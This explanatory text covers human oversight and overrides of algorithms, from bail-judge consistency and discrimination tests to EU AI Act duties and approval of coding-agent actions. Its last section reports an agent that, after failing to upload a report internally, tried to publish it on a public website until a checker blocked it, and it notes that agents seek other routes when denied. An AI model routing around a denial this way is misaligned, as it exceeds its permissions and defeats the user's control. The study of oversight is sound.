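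Someone who holds a value should apply it to similar cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The study excluded decisions that no simple model could explain, so these figures may overstate the magistrates' consistency.

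A magistrate who decides consistently but differently from her colleagues may be acting on a sincere value, but defendants' freedom then depends on who is on duty. Models of two Harris County magistrates gave different decisions in 94% of the cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. If one of the magistrates believes that young people deserve leniency, the court could adopt or reject that as a policy, but it could hardly defend applying it only on some shifts.

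Reviewers should also total the effects of overrides on each group, because a reason that sounds neutral in one case can harm a group across many cases. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges to adjust for differences in misconduct risk between white and Black defendants in New York City. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the unequal impact of release decisions.

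An override often disadvantages someone who isn't present. A caseworker who gives a training place to one job seeker takes it from another, so a reviewer should ask whether the caseworker considered the person who lost it.

All of these checks are easier if the person writes down a reason before anyone knows the outcome. The reason can still be an excuse, but the person can't tailor it to the outcome. About 18% of the Harris County decisions didn't fit any good simple model of the magistrate's usual practice. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for 100 of them and traced every one to an error in the data, a record from another county or a detail that the magistrate knew but the database left out. Without the notes, one pair of decisions would have looked arbitrary, because both defendants faced the same class of family assault charge and the magistrate released only one. The notes showed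 that the magistrate did so because the other defendant's violence was worse.

### Testing for a stable difference in values

People who override a system often say that they weigh possible mistakes differently, and this claim can be tested against a log of their decisions. Under the threshold rule, a judge who gives more weight to avoiding needless jailing than the system does should override only recommendations to jail, and only when the risk is between the system's threshold (0.20 in the earlier bail example) and her own higher one.

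*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) distinguishes *misaligned* people, who want something different from what the algorithm optimises for, from *noisy* people, who don't reliably recognise what they want. Misaligned people's overrides should cluster in a particular range of cases, while noisy people's should be scattered.

In the invented log below, three judges each decide twelve cases with the same risks. Each judge overrides six recommendations (in bold) and says that needless jailing is worse than the system assumes.

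| Predicted risk | Defendant's income | System | Judge Adams | Judge Baker | Judge Clark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Lower | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.16 | Lower | Release | Release | **Jail** | Release |
| 0.22 | Lower | Jail | **Release** | **Release** | **Release** |
| 0.24 | Higher | Jail | **Release** | Jail | **Release** |
| 0.27 | Lower | Jail | **Release** | Jail | Jail |
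| 0.29 | Higher | Jail | **Release** | **Release** | **Release** |
| 0.31 | Lower | Jail | **Release** | Jail | Jail |
| 0.32 | Higher | Jail | **Release** | Jail | **Release** |
| 0.38 | Higher | Jail | Jail | **Release** | **Release** |
| 0.41 | Higher | Jail | Jail | Jail | **Release** |
| 0.52 | Lower | Jail | Jail | **Release** | Jail |
| 0.60 | Higher | Jail | Jail | **Release** | Jail |

Judge Adams releases everyone with a risk up to 0.32 and jails everyone with a risk of 0.38 or more, so one threshold explains all twelve decisions. A threshold *t* implies that a mistaken release is 1/*t* − 1 times as bad as a needless jailing. This ratio is between 1.6 and 2.1 for Adams and 4 for the system. The pattern is unlikely to be luck, because only one of the 924 ways to place six overrides among twelve cases puts them in an unbroken run starting just above the system's threshold.

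No single risk threshold matches more than seven of Judge Baker's decisions. Baker jails a defendant with a risk of 0.16 and releases one with a risk of 0.60. A judge who differed from the system only in worrying more about needless jailing would release every defendant the system would release.

A single threshold between 0.41 and 0.52 explains ten of Judge Clark's decisions, but the two exceptions are both lower-income defendants. Clark jailed them at risks of 0.27 and 0.31 but released higher-income defendants with risks of up to 0.41. Two thresholds, one between 0.22 and 0.27 for lower-income defendants and one between 0.41 and 0.60 for the others, explain all the decisions. Under these thresholds, Clark treats a mistaken release as about three times as bad as a needless jailing when the defendant is poorer, and about equally bad when the defendant is richer. A general dislike of needless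 jailing can't explain this difference, but with only two exceptions, a longer log of Clark's decisions is needed before drawing a conclusion.

Real judges also make slips, so an analyst would find the threshold that fits most of a judge's earlier decisions and test how well it predicts later ones. The log has to include recommendations the judge followed, since these show where the band ends. Cases near the threshold are the most useful, because nearly every judge would jail someone with a risk of 0.95. The analyst should also check that the scores are equally accurate for each group. If they overstate the risk of poorer defendants, a judge who applies the same threshold to everyone will treat those defendants more harshly.

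### When there is no risk score to compare

Researchers who study discrimination often have no risk scores, so they compare outcomes. This comparison can mislead even when the decision-maker applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose a court releases everyone with a risk below 33%. In one group, half of the people released have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 30%. In another group, everyone released has a risk of 30%. The first group will offend less often after release (17.5% against 30%), so it will look as if the court held that group to a stricter standard.

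*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) addresses this problem by estimating each group's threshold and spread of risk together. This *threshold test*, applied to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, showed that comparing outcomes alone can mislead. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) explains the model, in which an officer searches someone whenever the chance of finding a weapon exceeds a threshold for that race and location. If officers search one group at a lower threshold, they are discriminating against it.

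The method has to use assumptions in place of the missing scores. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that its results depend on the statistical model's form and starting assumptions as well as on the data. A log of overrides avoids much of this problem if it records the score the judge saw.

### What the threshold test misses

A judge can pass the test even if her values match the system's. Adams would make the same twelve decisions if she shared the system's values but believed that everyone's true risk was 60% of the displayed score. Fear of blame can also shift a judge's threshold, as it seems to have done for judges facing reelection. Comparing the scores with outcomes can test the belief about risk, and the timing of a shift can suggest fear of blame.

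A person can also fail the test while applying a value perfectly. A doctor who respects every competent patient's refusal will override recommendations to treat at all levels of risk, so her overrides will look scattered. Sorting the log by whether the patient consented would reveal the rule. A judge who is lenient toward sole carers of young children will have two thresholds, like Clark, but a court might accept caring for a child, but not wealth, as a reason for release.

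*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) proves that if every characteristic of a defendant may affect a judge's values, any pattern of decisions will fit some set of values. A judge's claim to have different values can therefore be tested only if the assessor decides in advance which characteristics may affect those values.

Values can be tested as an explanation for a judge's decisions if some characteristics are assumed to matter only for prediction. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records, of whom 30% miss court, and jails others of the same race with short records, of whom at most 20% would have missed it. If a defendant's record matters only for predicting behaviour, stable values and accurate predictions can't explain both choices, even if the judge has private information. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges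 between 2008 and 2013 failed a test of this kind. They underreacted to the difference between the defendants with the lowest and highest predicted risks.

A judge could still reply that she cares about the record for its own sake, perhaps because she thinks people with clean records deserve more leniency. That view would usually make her more willing to release people with short records, so it wouldn't excuse the choices in this example. But in general, a judge who fails the test may have predicted badly or may have values that the researcher ruled out.

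*Revealed Information* (2024) considers an analyst who knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how that rate differs between defendants who would reoffend and those who wouldn't. The analyst can rule out some combinations of values and prior beliefs, but can't tell which of the remaining combinations is the judge's.

Some values also depend on what would have happened under a different decision. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a framework in which the loss from a decision can include regret about the alternative. For example, a judge might consider a crime by someone she released worse if jail would have prevented it. To apply that value, she needs estimates of what would happen under each decision, which a log with one risk score per defendant doesn't contain.

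### Testing a claim about trust

The justification "We would have lost their trust" is hard to refute until someone asks whose trust was at stake. The car-parts manager who leaves a sensor out of an independent shop might mean the trust of the shop's owner, other owners or customers, who may want different things.

The manager should also say what the owner would have lost confidence in. A record of the software's past recommendations might reassure an owner who distrusts the software, but better predictions won't help if he thinks the chain is trying to sell him unwanted stock.

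An override made to preserve trust can also be assessed by whether anyone asked the person whose trust was at stake, because people who guess what will preserve confidence can guess wrong. In the lung-scan experiment by Madanay and colleagues, a radiologist who overrode the AI to spare patients an alarming scan could have lost the confidence she was trying to keep.

Finally, the override should achieve more than the alternatives. Suppose a chain tries three approaches, each with a comparable group of 100 owners who dislike a recommendation.

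| What the chain does | Owners who keep cooperating |
|---|---|
| Follows the software and says nothing | 60 |
| Follows the software and explains why | 85 |
| Overrides the software | 90 |

Overriding keeps 30 more owners than saying nothing. But an explanation alone would have kept 25 of those 30, so the override adds only five. The chain can weigh those five against the sales it lost by leaving the part out of all 100 shops. It could test selling on consignment the same way.

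Appeals are another alternative, provided people can use them. England's examinations regulator suspended its 2020 appeals almost immediately, so nobody learned whether they would have satisfied students. Appeals are also better suited to correcting one student's grade than to answering an objection to the whole method.

The same questions apply to the family that asks for help. If an agency believes that investigations frighten other families out of asking for help, it could phone families in some districts before a visit to explain its purpose. It could then compare how many families in each district ask for help over the following year. If the calls lead more families to ask, the screener has less reason to leave a high-risk child unvisited.

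### Review by a panel that doesn't know the outcome

A panel can judge whether an override was reasonable at the time, but only if its members don't know what happened next. A reviewer who knows that a released defendant went on to attack someone will find it hard to treat the risk at the time of release as 25%. Reviews of medication overrides have the same weakness when the chart shows that the patient was later harmed.

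The agency can avoid it by saving a copy of the file as it stood when the person made the decision. The panel sees the recommendation, the evidence the person had and the reason they recorded. Someone outside the panel removes the outcome, the decision-maker's name and, where possible, details such as race that shouldn't matter. The panel should also see decisions that followed the system's recommendations, because overrides alone don't show when the same person chose not to override. Each reviewer answers alone before the panel discusses the case.

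Reviewers can assess such an override better by answering three separate questions than by giving one verdict on whether it was "appropriate". They can ask whether the person had the facts right, whether the person had authority to weigh the value, and whether the weight was within the range a reasonable colleague might give it. They will probably agree more often on the first two questions.

When reviewers disagree on values, the verdict depends on who sits on the panel. Suppose 60% of possible reviewers would approve of an override. A randomly chosen panel of three would approve it by majority about 65% of the time, and a panel of nine about 73% of the time. A larger panel makes the verdict more predictable, but the verdict still reflects what most reviewers prefer. The low agreement between Harris County magistrates suggests that a panel drawn from a decision-maker's own colleagues could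 split often.

A panel can publish how its reviewers split instead of reporting only the majority view. If they agree on the facts but divide evenly on how much weight to give them, the agency has found a gap in its policy, and it would be unfair to discipline the person who had to make the decision alone.

### Relying on a language model when no answer is known

People now ask large language models for recommendations that may never be confirmed by any outcome. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose judging such a recommendation by how far its support extends when the question changes. They call this *epistemic warrant* and divide it into four levels.

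| Level | Where the recommendation has support |
|---|---|
| None | Not even in the situation described |
| Conditional | In that situation, but not in every reasonable special case |
| Basic | In every reasonable special case, but not in every related situation |
| Strong | In all of these |

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so the researchers estimate it by questioning the model repeatedly. Suppose a college asks the model whether its students should have laptops or tablets, and it recommends laptops.

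1. Ask the identical question ten more times.
2. Reword it without changing its meaning, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
3. Ask about eight narrower cases, such as engineering students.
4. Ask about eight broader or related cases, such as high-school students.

If the model's preference changes in either of the first two steps, the recommendation gets no warrant. If it first changes in the third step, the warrant is conditional, and if it first changes in the fourth, the warrant is basic. If the preference never changes, the warrant is strong.

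This gives someone considering an override something specific to check. If the recommendation changes for engineering students, the person should find out what these students study. If it changes when the options swap places, it depends on their order, so there is little of substance to override.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 questions and seven models. The newest OpenAI model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 25 recommendations with no warrant and 36 with strong warrant, while a small Llama model gave 81 with no warrant and 15 with strong warrant. The result depends on which model answers the questions, even though warrant is supposed to be a property of the recommendation.

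With no right answers available, the researchers checked the method against human agreement. They asked 20 to 22 people each question and measured

agreement = difference between the two options' votes ÷ total votes

The score for agreement among people is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. Recommendations with more warrant tended to have higher agreement scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the models and a weaker, unreliable correlation for the small Llama model. Warrant also gave the researchers information that the models' stated confidence didn't. Two models were 100% confident about whether a musician should sell out a 100-seat venue or sell 750 tickets in a 1,000-seat one, yet both changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

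Agreement is a rough measure, though. People split about 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, but the evidence on that question is much better than the split suggests. In another check, experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions meant to represent the four levels equally. The models' results matched the intended level 30% to 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

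A model can also be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for every answer, and that asking more questions wouldn't expose a bias that affects them all. They treat the result as one input to a decision, alongside the stakes and how easily someone could reverse it. Even strong warrant is weak evidence against a values-based override, because a model that always puts survival ahead of comfort will pass every test, while a dying patient may still reasonably choose comfort.

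### Testing a person's skill at overriding

An organisation can test how well people oversee a system before a real mistake occurs. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. A checklist covers whether the person has had training and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, assessors watch people supervise a system for a set time and record whether they notice errors, step in when necessary and override accurately.

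One way to run the second kind of test is to plant errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a *reliance drill*, in which a tester secretly alters an AI system's advice to see whether its users notice. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In their main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and a tester puts medical mistakes in some of the drafts.

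The choice of planted errors determines what the drill measures. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. If a doctor accepts a planted error that she would have made herself, she has shown a gap in her knowledge rather than over-reliance, so testers need to know how well she does without the system. They also need to include correct advice, because a doctor who rejected all advice would catch every planted error.

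Drills can do harm. A doctor might send the altered email, so someone has to be ready to stop it. Hunter and colleagues suggest timing drills to avoid emergencies. Where an error could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, they suggest running drills only in a separate training environment. Staff may also become anxious, switch to AI tools that nobody monitors or start rejecting good advice, and the researchers recommend debriefing them after each drill. They argue for drills and describe experiments that could test whether drills are worthwhile, but they don't show that people who pass will catch more real errors.

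Simulators let testers create dangerous situations safely. The best evidence on them so far is the survey of airline pilots, who reported responding better to real collision advisories if their training had included unannounced ones. The survey supports using surprise in training, but it relies on pilots' memories and doesn't show that a simulator score predicts how a particular pilot will respond.

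The planted-error experiments with nurses, physicians and emissions checkers show that such tests can detect differences between groups or conditions, but predicting one person's performance at work is harder. In a test of ten cases with three errors, a reviewer's score for catching errors can only be zero, one, two or three, so one lucky guess can make a mediocre reviewer look good.

A test can also be too different from real work. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that many studies of clinical AI make people accept or reject an output when real clinicians would use part of it. A wrong diagnosis might still prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient, but a simple score would count only the wrong diagnosis. They suggest having radiologists write their findings in their own words, as they would for a real patient. They also warn that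 results from one use of AI may not apply to another, so a doctor who resists a bad second opinion might still fail to notice that an alert is wrong.

Another approach is to ask people how they reached a decision. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger consider a decision good if the person can give their own justified reasons for it. They propose a questionnaire with statements such as "I am confident that I understand the consequences and risks of the recommendation", adapted from scales used in education and healthcare. Neither their questionnaire nor the closest existing one they found, which has 14 items on reflective thinking, has been validated yet. People may also overrate how carefully they think.

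Scenario tests that change one fact at a time can assess a values-based override more directly than planted errors can, because a tester can't plant an error in a question with no right answer. For example, a tester could write four versions of a case in which software recommends sending a frail patient to a rehabilitation centre.

| What changes from the original case | What a doctor who respects patients' choices should do |
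|---|---|
| Nothing: the patient understands the risk and wants to go home | Override |
| The patient wants to go to the centre | Follow |
| The patient is too confused to understand the risk | Reconsider, and find out who can decide for the patient |
| The patient is poorer | Override, if the same care is available at home |

A doctor who sends home only the wealthier patient isn't applying the value she claims. To check an override against the value given for it, a person needs to know what follows from that value but doesn't need to share it.

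But a doctor who sees all four versions together will remember the earlier ones and spot the pattern. Vardi and Sedoc note that a language model is easier to test because a tester can ask each version in a new session. With people, a tester can spread the versions over several months among unrelated cases, or give each version to a different group, which shows whether a department is consistent but not whether any one doctor is. Doctors' answers on paper may also be more principled than their decisions on a busy ward, so the hospital would need to compare the answers with the overrides in its log.

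## What do law and design require for override to work?

Several laws now require that a person be able to override high-stakes software. A reviewer who formally has that power can still be unable to use it, perhaps because the office allows two minutes per case or a manager counts every disagreement against them.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applicants and for deciding who gets public benefits. Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system's supplier must enable the people who oversee it to:

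- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so suppliers have some room to decide what a given system needs. But for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

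The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous. The article sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and doesn't forbid employers from penalising staff for overriding a system.

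None of these duties applies yet. The first were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare office could therefore run an unchanged older system until then without meeting Article 14.

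Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. It gives rights to the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act equips the person overseeing the system. People generally have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

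An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Other jurisdictions rely on human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a Canadian rule that a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review", which the statute defines as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. Vietnam's AI law bans obstructing or disabling mechanisms for human oversight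 of AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*.

### Can requiring oversight make things worse?

Green examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws and several documents about Allegheny County's screening tool. He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

Green's argument starts from a dilemma in public services. Officials should treat everyone by the same rules, but they should also respond to each person's circumstances. A government that requires both an algorithm and a human reviewer appears to get consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the reviewer. This works only if reviewers can spot and correct the algorithm's mistakes, and he concludes that the vast majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably.

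He argues that the requirement also does harm. It makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to override it.

Some of the experiments described earlier support Green. Under the AI Act, reviewers should remain aware of automation bias, but planted errors misled even physicians with AI training.

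Green doesn't want governments to abandon human review or ban algorithms. He wants the main safeguard to come before an agency starts using one, in two stages:

1. The agency justifies in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It gives evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions.
2. The agency publishes this justification and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

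An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail this review no matter who checked its output. Amsterdam did something similar to the first stage when it tested Smart Check on real applications and dropped it after poor results.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes oversee algorithms well and can catch problems that a review before launch would miss. Allegheny's staff partly compensated for faulty scores without knowing about the fault. The World Economic Forum cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. The figures don't show how many of the tool's mistakes the radiologists accepted.

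Article 14 of the AI Act treats human oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after a system meets the Act's other requirements, and not as a substitute for a sound system.

These replies weaken Green's claim about what people can do, but much of his proposal still holds. He asks agencies for evidence that oversight works in their own setting. A hospital with the radiologists' record could supply some, but an agency whose reviewers have no information beyond the score probably could not.

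### What a reviewer needs

A real power to override requires enough time, independent information, authority to change the decision and no penalty for changing it.

Even without a rule on overrides, an office can leave reviewers too little time to check the outputs they might override. Suppose a reviewer has 120 benefit cases in an eight-hour day, or four minutes each, but a proper check takes ten. The reviewer can check 48 cases and has to approve the other 72 unread. If 12 of the 120 outputs are wrong and nothing flags them, the reviewer will properly check only about five of the wrong ones.

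Reviewers need information from a source other than the algorithm's output, as Allegheny's staff had, because a reviewer who sees only a score can only accept it or guess.

An overseer needs the authority to act on the reason for an override as well as to make the decision. For example, a bail judge may be allowed to release a defendant, but not for the sake of the defendant's children. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have authority but doesn't specify which grounds it must cover.

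Fear of blame or extra work can deter people from overriding an algorithm, even without a formal penalty. Employers can also set targets that directly penalize disagreement with it.

In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth that managed patients' care after they left hospital. Its software estimated how long each patient would need in a rehabilitation centre or nursing home. According to STAT, managers told staff in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length and tightened the target to 1% in 2023. Staff who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the software was only a guide and didn't determine coverage.

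For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If a target like this applied to an average across patients, a case manager could give one patient five extra days only by shortening other patients' stays.

Agreement targets have the same effect. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and managers require staff to agree with it at least 97% of the time. A reviewer who spots all 100 errors can correct only 30 without missing the target.

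### Saving overrides for the cases that matter

A reviewer who can make only 30 overrides has to choose which cases to use them on. *Budgeting Discretion* models this choice for a worker who has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period, two households need the same place in a housing programme. The default policy gives it to the needier one, and an override gives it to the other. The worker can see how much more the other household would benefit, if at all, and can override now or save the override for later.

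Let *W*(*t*, *k*) be the total gain the worker can expect from *k* overrides with *t* periods left. Using an override now is worthwhile if the present gain is at least

*W*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *W*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

This is the value of carrying that override into the remaining periods.

Suppose the gain from an override is nothing in 50% of periods, four extra months of stable housing in 30% and nine in 20%. The average is three months. A worker with one override and two periods left can expect three months from saving it, so it is worth using now for a gain of four. Following this rule over the two periods gives an expected total of

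0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.5 months

With three periods left, saving the override is worth 4.5 months, so the worker should pass up a gain of four months and override only for a gain of nine.

| Periods left | Overrides left | Smallest gain that justifies an override |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 months |
| 2 | 1 | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 | Any gain |

Over three periods, the worker can expect to gain 5.4 months with one override and nine with no limit.

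Waiting matters most when a few cases are far more important than the rest. In this example, using the override at the first opportunity would give 5.25 months, almost as much as the best strategy. If the gain were instead one month in 45% of periods and 51 months in 5%, the average gain would still be three months, and using the override at the first opportunity would still give 5.25. But holding out for the large gain until the last period would give about 7.7. If every gain doubled, the thresholds would double too, and the worker would make the same decisions.

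The model counts only the total benefit. A policymaker who believes the neediest household should come first could see every one of these overrides as a loss.

The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offers more support but is scarcer. Because the caseworkers used their own judgment rather than a formula, the researchers had to reconstruct a default. They fitted a simple decision tree to the placements and counted each departure from its predictions as an override.

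When places in transitional housing opened up, caseworkers became less likely to send households to a shelter when the tree had predicted transitional housing. The odds of this override fell by about 5% for each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of the opposite override, from shelter to transitional housing, rose by about 2%, though this result was marginally significant. Both patterns reversed when households left shelters.

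The odds of any override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. Caseworkers may have used their discretion early in the week instead of saving it. But households that had waited over the weekend may have been in worse trouble on Monday, and fewer staff worked at weekends.

Overrides varied with the space available, but that would probably happen even if caseworkers never planned ahead. Caseworkers had no fixed number of overrides, and the researchers couldn't observe how much each household gained.

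*Budgeting Discretion* suggests that software should help workers see when an override is worth saving for later. That could help where housing really is scarce. If the only limit is a manager's target for how often workers agree with the algorithm, dropping the target would help more.

### How people approve and interrupt AI agents

People can also run out of attention, even when nobody limits their overrides. Programmers now face this problem with *AI agents*, which carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. An agent can ask its user to approve each step.

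Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most actions are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic checker called auto mode blocked 89%.

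| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the checker to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

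Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the checker would have stopped.

By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off approvals for individual steps or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

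Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study warns that some tools use past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking. If people gave those approvals out of fatigue, the tool would still treat them as permission.

Experienced users seem to supervise differently. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

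Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate shift from approving each action in advance to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a weaker conclusion from the same study, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Neither figure shows whether people interrupted at the right moments. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with the agent from the start.

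### Where to put the person

These results suggest asking people about a few important decisions rather than every step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before they begin. Users already question plans much more often than single commands. Some of them may only prefer another approach, but a plan also lets people object to the goal itself, which a request to run one command rarely reveals.

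The study also suggests matching permissions to risk. An agent could carry out low-risk actions freely, ask before risky ones and never take some others. People would then have fewer requests to read. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when its automatic checker is on.

Interrupting works best when the user can undo what the agent has done. A programmer who notices a bad edit 20 minutes late can restore the earlier version of the file, but can't recall a secret that the agent has published. In Anthropic's data, the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, so a stop button is a weak safeguard against irreversible actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let users undo an agent's other actions as well as its code changes. The paper presents all these proposals as ideas for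 future studies to test.

Rejecting one action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead. An automatic checker blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A user who objects to the result, and not just to the method, has to change the task or stop the agent.
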